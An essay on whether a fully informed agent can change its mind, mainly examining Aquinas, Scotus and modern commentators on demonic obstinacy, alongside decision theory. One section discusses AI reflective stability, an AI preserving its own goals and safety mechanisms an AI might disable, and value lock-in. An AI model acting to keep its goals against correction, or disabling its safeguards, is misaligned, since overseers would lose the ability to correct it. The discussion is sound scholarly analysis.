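# Can an Agent with Complete Information Revise Its Choices? Reflective Stability and Value Lock-in

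## What complete information and revision mean

An agent has complete information about a choice when it has all the information relevant to that choice. Philosophers, theologians and computer scientists have all asked whether such an agent could still change its mind after deciding. Suppose Ruth accepts a job in another city on Monday and turns it down on Friday because she learned on Wednesday that the company was about to close the office where she would have worked. Most people who change their minds can point to a reason like this. Now suppose an agent already knew on Monday that the office was about to close, along with everything else that mattered, and weighed all of it before accepting. If that agent turns the job down on Friday, it is hard to see what reason it could give.

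The question comes from a thirteenth-century debate about angels. In the article *Whether the will of the demons is obstinate in evil?*, Thomas Aquinas held that an angel, unlike a human being, cannot go back on a choice. Today decision theorists ask the question about ideally rational choosers, and AI safety researchers ask it about programs that could rewrite their own goals and about societies whose values might become permanently fixed.

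### Four grades of complete information

"Everything relevant" covers four different things, and an agent can have some of them without the rest.

An agent with complete information knows every relevant fact about the world, but it may not have worked out what those facts imply. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) gives an example in which someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the correct product. The product determines the two primes, so no further observation of the world would help, but finding them may take more computation than the agent can do.

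An agent with full inference has drawn every consequence of what it knows. Philosophers call this logical omniscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) defines an agent as logically omniscient if, whenever it knows all the statements in a set and A follows logically from that set, it also knows A. Every agent in the standard formal model of knowledge is logically omniscient, because in that model an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every possible world compatible with the agent's information. If p entails q, then q is true in every world where p is, so an agent that knows p also knows q. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded this approach, already saw that people are not logically omniscient, since someone who knows p may fail to notice that q follows.

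An agent can run out of inferences without achieving full inference. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) describes an agent that applies its rules of inference to what it knows, adds the results, and repeats the process until it reaches a fixed point, where the rules yield nothing new. An agent with limited resources can reach that point while knowing only part of what its knowledge entails.

Full attention means having every relevant consideration in mind when choosing. A doctor may know that her patient is allergic to penicillin, and may have ruled out a certain drug last month, but then prescribe it at the end of a long shift because she isn't thinking of the allergy. Logicians model such lapses with awareness logic, which treats explicit knowledge of a statement as implicit knowledge of it plus awareness of it. When the doctor prescribes the drug, she has only implicit knowledge of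 the allergy.

Full experience means knowing at first hand what each option is like to live through. The usual example of someone who lacks it is Frank Jackson's Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Suppose Mary knows the entire science of colour, has drawn every consequence from it, and has all of it in view. Arvan explains in *Transformative Experiences* that the philosopher L. A. Paul uses Mary to show that she still seems not to know what it is like to see colour, which she could learn only by seeing it. Paul's own example, in *Becoming a Vampire*, is a person deciding whether to become a vampire, who cannot choose in the natural way, by comparing what the two lives would be like. Parenthood is a more ordinary case. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, other people's testimony cannot tell you what it will be like to be you after you have a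 child.

It is awkward to assume that an agent has this last grade of information. The same encyclopedia points out that having a child also changes what a person cares about, so an agent that somehow acquired full experience before choosing might no longer want what it originally wanted.

### Six routes to a change of mind

A mind can change in at least six ways.

1. A new fact. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, imagine offering someone a choice between two lottery tickets, one in each hand. She does not care which she gets until she learns that the left one is the winner. She wanted a winning ticket all along, and only her information has changed.
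2. A new inference from old facts. Another of their characters, Logan, prefers Shakespeare to Goethe and Melville to Shakespeare. He notices this, and comes to prefer Melville to Goethe, though nobody has told him anything.
3. A shift of attention. The doctor remembers the allergy and tears up the prescription. She has learned nothing, and the conclusion she acts on is a month old.
4. A change of desire that no reason caused. Heroin, lack of sleep, brain damage, pregnancy and growing up may all alter what a person wants by acting on the nervous system.
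5. A change in what it pays to do once the situation has moved on. In a puzzle of Gregory Kavka's, which Mele, in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, discusses, you win money if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. You are free to change your mind after the money arrives, and by then drinking gains you nothing.
6. Interference from outside. Someone else changes the agent's mind for it, by slipping it a drug or by editing its code.

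An argument that complete information makes a choice final must rule out all six routes to revision, and every argument below has to meet that test. Three of the routes look easy to rule out. An agent that has every fact, present and future, has no new ones to learn, and one that has drawn every inference has no new ones to draw. Full attention prevents a shift of attention, but only while it lasts, and an agent that had everything in mind on Monday may not on Friday. The definition of complete information does not obviously rule out the other three routes, which are a change of desire, a change in incentives, and interference.

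A numerical example shows why it is useful to keep the routes apart. Decision theorists represent how much an agent wants an outcome with a number called its utility. The expected value of an act (often called expected utility) is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Under the standard theory, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of a student deciding whether to apply to a university. She puts her chance of acceptance at 40 per cent, values acceptance at 20 after counting the effort, and values wasted effort at −10. Applying is therefore worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2. Not applying is worth 0, so she applies.

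If she learns that her chance is really 20 per cent, applying is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4, and she drops the idea. She also drops it if her chance stays at 40 per cent but she comes to value a place at the university less, say at 10 instead of 20, because 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2. An observer would see the same change of mind in both cases. A student who knew from the start whether the university would take her could not change her mind because of news about her chances, but she could still change it because she came to value a place less.

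Some economists deny that people ever lose interest in this way. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that basic tastes are stable and the same for everyone, and that an apparent change of taste is a change in something else, such as information or costs. On their account, a heroin addict wants euphoria throughout, but taking heroin makes euphoria harder to produce later. Someone who gave up shoulder pads after the 1980s always wanted social distinction, and shoulder pads stopped providing it. If Stigler and Becker are right, complete information rules out much more revision than it seems to, because basic desires don't change and so can't prompt a revision.

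Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view, and their reply is persuasive at least for drugs and brain damage. If preferences are states of the nervous system, which heroin disrupts, it would be surprising if heroin left every basic preference unchanged. Economists can usually build a model with fixed tastes that fits the behaviour, but that does not make the model true, and its extra assumptions may be as ad hoc as the change of taste they replace.

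They also describe a case that falls between two of the routes. An outgoing person learns from a letter that someone she loved has died, and she loses her taste for company. She has learned a new fact, but it gives her no reason to think less of parties; it just changes her. So when a change of mind follows a piece of news, the news may have caused the change without giving a reason for it.

### Judgements, plans and final aims

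The routes describe how a mind changes. It also matters what changes, which can be a judgement, a plan or a final aim.

A judgement is the agent's view of which option is better, and this is what the lottery player revises. A plan is what the agent intends to do, and it can change while the judgement stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with John Broome's treatment of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. Suppose that submitting to God and saving Isaac are such different values that neither option is better than the other, nor are they equally good. Then Abraham can reasonably set out. At the foot of the mountain, it seems he can just as reasonably turn back, even though this is worse than never having left, because the journey has already damaged the trust between father and son. He can change his plan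 this way without having learned anything new, and he still ranks neither option above the other.

Broome (2001), in *Are Intentions Reasons?*, thinks that rationality requires an agent to act on an intention unless the agent repudiates it, but that an agent can repudiate an intention without having a reason to. If so, complete information does not by itself make an agent keep to its plan. People often have a motive to keep to their plans because thinking everything through again takes time and effort. The idealised agents that Michael Bratman called "frictionless deliberators" lack this motive. *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality* begins its account of how activities hold together over time with these agents.

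A final aim is something an agent wants for its own sake and uses to judge everything else. One way to find a person's final aims is to keep asking her to justify her preferences until she can only say that she likes one thing more than another. Revising a final aim is stranger than revising a plan, because the agent changes the standard by which it would have judged the revision. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (2026) has a separate category for this kind of change, in which the criterion for selecting or judging changes is itself changed.

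All three kinds of revision differ from carrying out a conditional plan. Suppose Ruth decided on Monday to take the job unless the company closed the office. If the office closes and she turns the job down on Friday, she is following Monday's decision. An agent that foresees every turn of events could include all of its later switches in its original plan, so it might seem to an observer to change its mind often without ever revising anything.

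Even ordinary learning comes close to this. On the standard Bayesian account, when a person learns that A is true, her new degree of belief in any claim is the one she previously gave it on the supposition that A. In symbols, Q(·) = P(·|A), where P represents her old degrees of belief and Q her new ones. Suppose a ticket holder gives her ticket a 0.001 per cent chance of winning, but a 99.999 per cent chance on the supposition that the winning number is 12345, the number she saw on the ticket. When 12345 comes up, she greatly revises her judgement about the ticket, but she keeps the rule by which she forms such judgements, and that rule had already settled what she would think.

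### Reflective stability and value lock-in

In AI safety, a goal or decision rule is called reflectively stable if an agent that has it, and could change it, would choose to keep it. The Alignment Forum's *Reflective stability* gives the example of an AI that cares only about paperclips. If it can design its own successor, it will build only another AI that cares only about paperclips. A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected value clears some threshold, is not reflectively stable. It would approve of building another satisficer, but it might also approve of building a maximiser, since it expects a maximiser's results to clear the threshold too. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) describes the engineering version of the problem as building safety mechanisms that an AI would not disable if it could.

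A goal can be reflectively stable without being good. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, points out that agents of different designs may each want to keep their own design, so this wish cannot show which of them is right. An accident or another party's interference could still change a reflectively stable goal, because reflective stability covers only the changes that the agent would make by choice.

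Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values shapes the future for a very long time and is very hard to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, defines global lock-in by what is likely to happen. Before the lock-in, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by what is possible, as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change.

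Forethought concedes that its definition does not separate people who rashly fix their current best guess from a thoughtful society that has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind, but remains open to doing so. This is the difference that matters for a fully informed agent, because an argument that it will not revise its choices may not show that it cannot. People can also fix their values without good information. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a religious believer who uses advances in neuroscience to make it much harder for himself to change his mind about his faith, and who never undoes the modification. He could do this without learning anything more about whether his religion is true.

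## Aquinas's argument that a complete judgement cannot be undone

Aquinas wrote about the minds of angels to explain the Christian teaching that demons are angels who turned away from God and never turn back. Theologians called them obstinate for this reason. The third-century theologian Origen had disagreed, arguing that any created will can always turn to good or to evil, so even demons might one day repent. Aquinas objected that, by the same reasoning, the saints in heaven might one day fall, and could never be sure of their happiness.

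Aquinas still had to explain why a free being would never change its mind. Joseph Dowd's blog post *A problem for Aquinas's explanation of demonic obstinacy* (2011) describes earlier and rival explanations. Gregory the Great suggested that God does not restore the demons because they sinned more seriously than human beings did. Bonaventure, a contemporary of Aquinas, thought that each kind of creature has a certain period to repent, and that the demons' time had run out. Neither explanation depends on how a demon thinks, but according to Hoffmann's *Necessary (and Free?) Obstinacy* (2020), theologians from Aquinas onwards also looked for a psychological cause.

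### Four texts on the minds of angels

For Aquinas, an angel is a thinking being without a body. Human beings form concepts from what they see and hear, combine these into judgements, and reason step by step from one judgement to the next. An angel has its concepts from the start and sees in a single act how they are connected, including which conclusions follow from which premises.

Feser (2023) explains in *Aquinas on the Fixity of the Will After Death* that angels and human beings want things in the same basic way. The will inclines towards whatever the intellect judges to be good. For example, someone works to earn money, wants the money to feed her family, and wants to feed her family so that they will flourish. Aquinas thought that every such chain ends in one final aim, happiness, although people disagree about what will make them happy.

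Aquinas first applied this theory to demons in his early commentary on the *Sentences*, a theology textbook by Peter Lombard. As Feser summarises the passage, Aquinas compared a demon to the licentious person in Aristotle's ethics, who is so used to bad pleasures that he no longer sees anything to regret. Aristotle distinguished him from the weak-willed person, who does wrong and regrets it. Aquinas thought that even the licentious person can reform while he is alive, because the passions that led him astray can still change. An angel has no passions, and it did not arrive at its final aim through an inquiry that could have gone wrong, so it has nothing to go back and correct.

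In *De veritate* ("On truth"), Aquinas lists three influences that lead people to choose badly, and gives a remedy for each. Someone carried away by passion can return to his sound view of what he ultimately wants once the passion subsides. A bad habit may corrupt one of a person's appetites, but never all of them. For example, the appetite that drives people to attempt hard things may push a lustful person into efforts that weaken his habit. Better reasoning can correct a mistake in reasoning.

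Aquinas thinks none of these remedies would work for an angel. An angel has no passions that could subside, and its only appetite is the will, so when it wants something, it wants it completely. It also grasps whatever it judges in the same way that we grasp that a whole is greater than its part. We don't reach that belief by argument, and no argument could make us give it up. He concludes that angels cannot set aside a judgement they have once accepted, "whether it be true or false".

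*Whether the will of the demons is obstinate in evil?*, an article in the *Summa Theologiae*, argues that the intellect moves the will, so a will is only as changeable as the intellect behind it. A human being reasons from one consideration to another and may go either way, so people can reverse a choice after making it, while an angel is free to choose otherwise only before it has chosen.

In the same article, Aquinas considers the objection that the demons seem to have lost their motive for sinning, since they sinned by wanting a kind of excellence that they now know they cannot have. He replies that the devil no longer believes he can get what he wanted, but still wants it. He is like a man who has decided on a murder and then loses the power to commit it, but would still do it if he could. So a demon can change its mind about what is achievable without changing its final aim.

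Aquinas's fullest account comes in *De Malo*, a late work that Richard Regan translated as *On Evil* (2003). There he says that anyone's choices can change because they learn something new, because an emotion or habit comes or goes, or because God turns their will through grace, the help that God gives freely. The first two causes do not affect an angel's view of the natural world, because an angel always has in mind everything it can know by nature.

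The angels did have one open choice, which was whether to accept or refuse the beatific vision, the direct sight of God that no creature can reach by its own power. Aquinas argues that a creature takes on anything new according to its nature, so an angel turns towards this end, or away from it, as permanently as it knows things. Angels still choose among different means after that, but everything chosen by the demons, the angels who refused, is sinful because "the force of their first choice abides in their every choice".

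### The argument step by step

Together, the four texts give an argument with eight premises, each meant to close at least one of the six routes to a change of mind.

1. An agent wills only what it judges to be good, so its will changes only if its judgement changes. This rules out a change of desire that bypasses judgement.
2. An angel has no body, so no passion or bodily habit can alter its judgement. This rules out the kind of change of desire that heroin or lack of sleep may cause.
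3. An angel has only one appetite, so nothing in it pulls against its choice. This rules out a change of desire in which a rival wish gains strength.
4. An angel knows everything that it can know by nature. This rules out new facts about the natural order.
5. An angel sees what follows from its knowledge without reasoning step by step. This rules out new inferences.
6. An angel holds its judgement as people hold first principles. This is supposed to rule out a shift of attention that would loosen the judgement.
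7. An angel's choice settles its final aim, by which it judges everything else. This stops a change in what it pays to do from affecting the aim, though the angel may still switch to better means.
8. God does not give a fallen angel the grace that would turn it back. This rules out interference from outside, since Aquinas thinks that only God can move a will.

Therefore an angel never revises its choice of a final aim.

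The conclusion applies only to final aims, so plans can still change. If Ruth were an angel and the job were only a means to something else, she could accept it on Monday and turn it down on Friday. The last premise, unlike the others, is about what God does rather than how an angel thinks. In *De veritate*, Aquinas calls divine justice the first and principal cause of the demons' obstinacy, ahead of their single appetite and their way of knowing.

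The French Dominican Reginald Garrigou-Lagrange, a twentieth-century follower of Aquinas, gave a much shorter version in *The Angelic Will*. An angel considers everything involved in its choice at once, so nothing that happens afterwards can surprise it. If someone told a demon that it had failed to foresee some consequence, it would answer that it had foreseen it. It therefore sees no reason to reverse its choice. The argument rests on the principle that nobody can prefer something without first judging it better here and now. Duns Scotus and Francisco Suárez, scholastics who wrote after Aquinas, rejected that principle.

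This version is close to the puzzle about Ruth, who already knew on Monday that the office would close. But someone can foresee a consequence and still give it the wrong weight. A man who drinks heavily on Saturday may know that he will have a headache on Sunday, and still regret drinking when Sunday comes. He has learned no new fact, but he now has the headache and no longer wants the wine. Garrigou-Lagrange can reply that an angel has no body and so no such swings of desire. That is fair, but it means that foresight alone does not make the choice final.

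### Why nothing could replace a final aim

Scholars disagree about which premises matter most. Dowd, in *Aquinas on Demonic Obstinacy* (2015), and Hoffmann have both suggested that Aquinas's texts contain importantly different arguments. Feser replies that the texts differ in detail and emphasis but share one basic argument. He adds that he cares less about exegesis than about finding the most plausible argument in them.

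Feser's version depends on what it means for an aim to be final. Suppose I want to get to San Francisco and plan to fly. If I learn that the bus is much cheaper and not much slower, I may change my plan, because I can judge both options by how well they get me to San Francisco. An agent could give up its final aim only if it came to regard some other aim as more final and judged the first aim by that one. But if an aim is final for an agent, the agent doesn't regard any other aim as more final, so Feser concludes that it can never give that aim up.

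Aquinas also argues that to repent of an action, a person must recognise some higher good that the action obstructed. Similarly, we correct a mistake in reasoning by going back to principles more basic than the mistake. If the mistake concerns the most basic principle, we have no more basic principle to appeal to.

This argument proves less than Feser wants. An agent cannot have E as its final aim while regarding something else as more final. But it doesn't follow that an agent whose final aim is E today must still have that aim tomorrow, just as being unable to be in Paris and Rome at once doesn't stop anyone from travelling between them. The argument does show that E will never give the agent a reason to replace E, which is the idea behind what AI researchers call goal preservation, but something other than a reason based on E might still replace it.

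People do seem to replace their final aims. Feser answers that, strictly speaking, a living person's will has not yet settled on any final aim. It is like a bullet in flight, which has a direction but might still be deflected. This protects the argument from counterexamples but also makes it hard to test, because whenever someone abandons what looked like a final aim, Feser can say that it was never final.

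To explain what can change a person's choice, Feser imagines that he has concluded, after some reasoning, that the best life is one of political activism, but has a weakness for alcohol. Drink may distract him from the considerations that led him to activism, until drinking seems the worthier pursuit. Feser grants that a good book or a conversation could also change his mind, but points out that reading and talking both require senses, and therefore a body.

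Feser uses this to extend the argument to human souls after death, which Aquinas thought were as fixed as angels. A soul without a body has no bodily appetites and receives nothing from the senses. Feser thinks the argument depends more on these two absences, of rival appetites and of new information, than on the angels' ability to know everything in a single act. In support, he notes that Aquinas's main argument about the soul after death in the *Summa contra Gentiles* does not appeal to that ability.

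If Feser is right, an agent only needs to stop receiving new information for its choice to become fixed, even if the information it has is incomplete. A hermit with a few false beliefs, no visitors and no bodily appetites would be as firmly attached to his final aim as an angel. His aim would be fixed because he was isolated, and he might have judged poorly in choosing it.

Feser also goes too far in saying that it doesn't matter whether the soul still thinks in steps. Logan came to prefer Melville to Goethe by drawing an inference, without new information or a new appetite. Feser's activist reached his supposed final aim by reasoning, so more reasoning could presumably lead him away from it. To rule this out, Aquinas needs the claim that an angel has already drawn every inference, which Feser treats as secondary.

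In *That All Shall Be Saved* (2019), David Bentley Hart rejects the idea that a will cannot change without a body. Feser reports that Hart calls it "just a blank assertion" and raises two objections. The first is that if a will needs a body to change, the angels could not have made even their first choice. The second is that Christians believe the dead will get their bodies back at the resurrection, after which they should be able to change their minds again.

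Feser answers the first objection by distinguishing between settling on an aim and abandoning one. This seems right, because an undecided agent doesn't need a rival appetite to make up its mind. To answer the second, he compares the soul to clay. A potter can shape wet clay, but once the clay has been fired, water no longer softens it, and water poured into the pot takes the pot's shape. In the same way, a restored body will adapt to the soul without changing it.

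The comparison illustrates the claim but does not explain it. Feser said that books and conversations cannot change a dead person's mind because the dead have no senses, but they will have senses again after the resurrection. If their minds still cannot change then, the lack of new information is not the reason, and Feser has to rely on the argument about final aims, which does not by itself rule out every change.

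### Minds without divided desires

Rooney (2024), in *Knowing what you want*, defends Aquinas differently, by asking what would happen to an agent that knew its own mind perfectly. He borrows the idea of a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires, from Harry Frankfurt and Eleonore Stump. In Stump's example, someone wants to stay in a room because he is afraid to walk past a black cat on the way out. He may also want to get rid of the superstitious fear that makes him want to stay.

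Rooney argues that people have such conflicts largely because they don't know themselves well. In this life we learn about our own minds indirectly, through our dealings with the world, and we are rarely aware of all our desires at once. Aquinas thought that an angel, or a soul after death, knows itself directly. Rooney infers that such a being could not be mistaken about its beliefs or desires. Philosophers call mental states of this kind luminous.

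Rooney thinks that an agent that saw all its second-order desires together would end up with a consistent set, even if the sorting took some time. Those desires would then govern its other desires, as the man in the room would like his to govern his fear of the cat. The agent would identify completely with what it wanted, and would have no conflicting desire that could lead it to change its mind. Rooney allows that it might still feel some pull towards the good, as Aquinas thinks every creature does by nature, but the agent would already have taken this pull into account when it chose.

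Rooney says that luminosity gives an agent knowledge of itself but not of what is good. A demon may know exactly what it wants and be wrong to want it. This self-knowledge guards against changes of desire, but new facts could still change the agent's mind. Rooney therefore needs a second condition, that the agent never meets a new reason strong enough to make it reconsider.

Self-knowledge probably would not remove every conflict, either. Broome's Abraham, who ranks neither of his options above the other, could understand his own mind perfectly and still be torn. Knowing himself better would make him see the conflict more clearly. Rooney says that people usually have inconsistent desires because they are not aware of them all at once. He may well be right, but his argument requires luminosity to remove the other inconsistencies too, and he does not explain how it would. He says only that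 his conclusion follows whatever the selection procedure, provided the desires end up consistent.

### The first wrong choice

Aquinas seems to assume that the angels had everything relevant in mind when they chose, but his own explanation of how an angel could choose wrongly makes this hard to accept.

Aquinas says that a human being who commits adultery mistakes something evil for something good because passion or habit has distorted his judgement. The angels had no passions, and before their first sin they had no bad habits. So in *The Malice Of The Angels With Regard To Sin*, another part of the *Summa Theologiae*, he describes a different way to sin, which is to choose a good thing while ignoring the rule that applies to it, as when someone prays without following the order laid down by the Church. The devil wanted to be like God and to have perfect happiness, which is a good thing to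 want, but he wanted to get it by his own power and not as a gift. Aquinas says that this kind of sin requires only "absence of consideration of the things which ought to be considered", not ignorance.

This is a change from *De veritate*, where he had attributed a false judgement to the sinning angel. In the new account, the angel needs no false belief. It knew that it could receive this happiness only through grace, but it was not attending to that fact when it chose. The doctor who wasn't thinking of her patient's allergy was in the same position, and she could tear up the prescription once she remembered. It seems that the angel too could later consider what it had neglected, which is a difficulty for the new account.

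The angels also lacked some of the facts. Rooney points out that, for Aquinas, only God considers everything at once, and angels cannot know the future or God's free decisions unless God reveals them. Aquinas also denied that angels can read the hidden thoughts of other minds. So an angel could not have known in advance what every free creature would do, but would have learned this over time. It would also have had occasions to reconsider, because Aquinas says in *On Evil* that an angel's acts of intellect and will follow one another.

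An angel has complete knowledge only of what it can know by nature, but the choice that is supposed to be permanent concerned an end beyond nature. Aquinas connects the two with the principle that a creature takes on anything new in the manner of its own nature. He needs a further reason to think that this principle covers how firmly the creature holds what it takes on, because a mind that never gives up what it sees clearly might still give up something it has seen less clearly.

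Aquinas's comparison with first principles has a similar weakness. We cannot give up the belief that a whole is greater than its part, because we see that it is true. If the angel's choice depended on overlooking something, the angel did not see that it was choosing well in the way that we see this principle is true. Aquinas says that an angel holds even a false judgement irreversibly, but the comparison does not support this, because the first principles we grasp are all true.

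Aquinas can give a better answer. The angel may have failed to consider the truth because it cared too much about its own excellence, and what it cares about still directs its attention. He says something like this in *On Evil*. The demons understand that God's goodness is better than theirs as the source of natural goods, but not as the source of supernatural goods, because they persist in the wickedness of their first choice. When a demon later notices the truth it neglected, it does not treat that truth as a reason to repent.

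Some critics think that this explanation leads to a regress. If the demon chose to ignore the truth, it must have thought that ignoring it was a good idea, which is another mistake that needs its own explanation, and so on. Rooney replies on Aquinas's behalf that an agent can ignore something voluntarily without deciding to, as long as it could have brought the truth to mind and did not. For example, a person who forgets a friend's birthday may be at fault even though she never decided to forget it.

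In *Anthropology, Ontology, and the Possibility of Post‐Mortem Repentance* (2023), Ty Monroe argues that Aquinas's position has ontological, logical and moral inconsistencies. According to Rooney, Monroe reasons that because Aquinas believes that reason moves the will and that every being naturally desires the good, Aquinas should expect a highly rational being to discover and correct its error. On this argument, Aquinas has to explain either how such a being could will evil for ever without misunderstanding anything, or why nothing could correct its misunderstanding.

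Other critics add that the demons suffer for their choice, and that over an eternity a rational being ought to notice its misery and work out the cause. This objection appeals to full experience, since the demons now know first-hand what it is like to live with their choice.

Rooney answers that only the beatific vision would force a demon to change its mind, because nobody who saw God directly could doubt what God wanted or fail to care about it. But the vision is salvation, and God gives it to those who have first chosen to trust him. Suffering and all other evidence leave room for disbelief, so a demon that persists in its choice is wrong but not irrational by its own standards.

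This explains how a demon could go on refusing, but not why it could never do anything else. According to Rooney, the angels at their creation were much like a human deciding whether to have faith, because they had evidence that could persuade them but that they were able to ignore. Some accepted it and others did not. If the evidence was good enough for the angels who accepted it, a fallen angel might accept it later, unless its first choice has made it unable or unwilling to consider the evidence properly. Aquinas and Rooney both say that the first choice has this effect. On this account, a demon's choice lasts because the demon is, in a sense, not paying attention to the evidence, which is nearly the opposite of having complete information.

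The blog post *The Immobility of the Angelic Will* (2026) offers another explanation of why the first choice lasts, comparing an angel's choices to tree rings. A tree keeps its old rings as it adds new ones, and in the same way each choice becomes a permanent part of what the angel is, and so a part of every later choice. Aquinas suggests something similar in *De veritate*, where he says that love can make sin natural to a spiritual being. The comparison explains why an angel could never erase its past, but not why it couldn't later choose to repent, since a tree keeps its old rings even if it starts to grow in a new direction.

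### Whether God could reopen the choice

Even if a demon would never change its own mind, God might change it, and Dowd asks in his 2011 post why God doesn't. Aquinas thinks that human beings cannot return from sin to justice by themselves either, and that God restores them through grace. It is not obvious why grace could not do the same for demons.

Dowd first considers a reply based on consent. According to Aquinas, God moves each thing in keeping with its nature, so when God restores a human being, that person freely accepts grace. A demon made its choice with all the knowledge it could have, so it can learn nothing more that could lead it to accept. God could perhaps turn its will anyway, but this would override the demon's nature, and arguably its freedom.

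*A problem for Aquinas's explanation of demonic obstinacy* then offers a way around this reply. Christians believe that Christ is one person with two natures and two wills, one divine and one human, and that what either will chooses, he chooses. The paper suggests that God could unite a demon with a human body and soul in the same way, giving it a human will as well as its own. With the help of grace, the human will could agree to have the demonic will put right, and this would count as the demon's own consent.

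Dowd sketches three defences for Aquinas. God might be unwilling to help because the demons' sin was so serious. The human soul might share the demon's knowledge and be unable to change its mind for the same reason. Or a demon that repented might still owe a punishment that Christ's death does not cover, because Christ took on a human nature and not a demonic one.

The first defence appeals again to the gravity of the sin, an explanation Aquinas had rejected. Dowd himself sees no reason why the union would have the effect the second defence requires. The third is about whether God would save a demon that had changed its mind, so it does not show that the demon couldn't change it. Dowd later said that his interpretation of Aquinas had changed, but his question is still worth asking anyone who thinks a demon's way of knowing is enough to make its choice final.

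In *On Evil*, Aquinas concedes that God could turn the demons' will to good by his absolute power, but says that this would not suit their nature. The argument therefore depends on God choosing not to interfere, and does not show that outside interference is impossible.

Monroe presses Aquinas on this choice, mainly about human souls after death. Either God withholds grace because of the condition souls are in when they die, although God created them to be in that condition, or God first decided to limit repentance to this life and the condition of souls merely fits that decision. Rooney replies that God permits people to persist in sin without intending it, and that withholding a miracle that would convert them does not make their sin necessary. This reply addresses whether God is to blame but leaves open whether grace could change their minds.

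The philosopher Robert Hartman asked why God would not remove the bad dispositions of the dead if he sometimes removes those of the living. Rooney answers that the damned have identified completely with their sinful desires, so removing those desires would mean removing all their second-order desires, and with them their identity. God also could not simply add a love of God to their existing desires, because the result would be incoherent. Grace can strengthen one of a living person's conflicting desires against the others, but a demon has no such conflict. If God gave a demon entirely new desires, it is unclear whether the demon would have changed its mind or God would have replaced it with a different mind.

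## Whether the will must follow the judgement

Aquinas argues that an angel cannot change its choice because it cannot change its judgement. This follows only if an agent always chooses what it judges best, and keeps choosing it for as long as the judgement lasts. Otherwise, Ruth could know everything about the job, judge on both Monday and Friday that she should take it, and still turn it down on Friday.

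In *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*, Hoffmann and Michon (2017) call a theory intellectualist if acts of the intellect fully account for every act of the will, and voluntarist if they don't. On an intellectualist theory, a complete and settled judgement leaves the will nothing to decide. Voluntarists think the will contributes something of its own.

### Duns Scotus on refusing a perfect good

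In the *Ordinatio*, Duns Scotus considers the case most favourable to the premise that the will must follow the judgement, in which the intellect presents the will with its ultimate end, which is good in every respect. He asks whether the will must then enjoy that end, meaning love it for its own sake, and answers that it need not.

Duns Scotus's opponents compared the will to the intellect. They argued that the ultimate end plays the same role in action that first principles play in theory, so the will cannot help embracing that end, just as the intellect cannot help accepting those principles. Aquinas used a similar comparison to explain why angels never give up a judgement. Scotus replied that the evidence for a first principle compels the intellect to assent, but that no amount of goodness in an object compels the will, which is as free towards a greater good as towards a lesser one.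 He also argued that, since anyone who accepts a principle must accept the conclusions that follow from it, the comparison would imply that anyone who wants an end must want the means to it, which he thought was false.

The opponents also argued that the will can turn away only from something with a flaw in it, and that the ultimate end has none. He replies that rejecting a thing is different from merely not willing it. Perhaps nobody can reject a perfect good, since there is nothing in it to object to, but the will can still refrain from willing it. He adds that nobody has proved that the will couldn't reject it.

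Two of his other arguments bear directly on complete information. In the first, he points out that a fire heats a nearby object more intensely than a distant one, but moving the object closer doesn't turn a free action into a necessary one. Seeing a good more clearly is like bringing it closer, which can strengthen the will's act but doesn't make it necessary. If this is right, completing an agent's information may change how strongly it wants something without removing its power to choose something else. An intellectualist would deny that the will resembles a fire in this respect, since on that view what the agent sees is exactly what moves it.

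The second argument is about attention. If the will had to love the ultimate end whenever the intellect was considering it, the will would also have to keep the intellect considering it, just as a heavy body that has to fall pushes aside whatever it can in its way. But according to Duns Scotus, we find that we can turn our thoughts from the ultimate end as freely as from anything else. He considers the reply that the will never turns our thoughts away, and that stray mental images distract us against our will. If so, a mind without a body would contemplate its end forever, which is close to Feser's view that souls after death have no bodily distractions to move them from their aims. Experience cannot refute this reply, because all our experience is of minds with bodies.

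Even so, the argument raises a problem for the claim that full attention keeps an agent's choice fixed. An agent that controls its attention could have every consideration in mind and then decide to think about something else, so maintaining full attention would itself depend on a choice.

Scotus asks in this text whether the will must love an end, not whether an angel can change its mind, but his answer also bears on revision. If the will can either embrace or not embrace what the intellect shows it, an agent with complete information could choose one thing on Monday and another on Friday even though nothing had changed in between. This would be a seventh route to a change of mind, and more information could not rule it out, because it doesn't require the agent to learn, infer or notice anything.

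Garrigou-Lagrange thought this made freedom a matter of chance. *The Angelic Will* accuses Duns Scotus of allowing choices without intellectual guidance, which it equates with haphazard impulse. The accusation is unfair as it stands, because Scotus says that the will "cannot have an act about something unknown". He holds that the intellect must show the will its options, and denies only that the intellect determines which one the will chooses.

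A better version of the complaint starts with Ruth turning the job down on Friday while still judging that she should take it. She may have had a reason, such as wanting to stay near her friends, but she had already weighed it and found it insufficient. Hoffmann and Michon point out that if she had found a good enough reason to go against her final judgement, she would have revised the judgement. So Scotus can explain why turning the job down attracted her, but not why she preferred it on Friday. Perhaps a free choice never has that kind of explanation, but then Scotus's agent is free to change its mind only in a way it could not justify to itself.

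### What else could keep a will constant

Voluntarists still believed that demons never repent, so they had to find another cause. The main proposals, as Hoffmann summarises them, were these:

| Theologian | What keeps a demon in evil |
| --- | --- |
| Thomas Aquinas | The fixity of its knowledge |
| Henry of Ghent | The force of its own will |
| Peter Olivi | God binds its will to evil |
| Duns Scotus | God causes it to love itself immoderately |
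| Peter Auriol | God causes a habit of wickedness in it |
| William of Ockham | God causes it to hate God |
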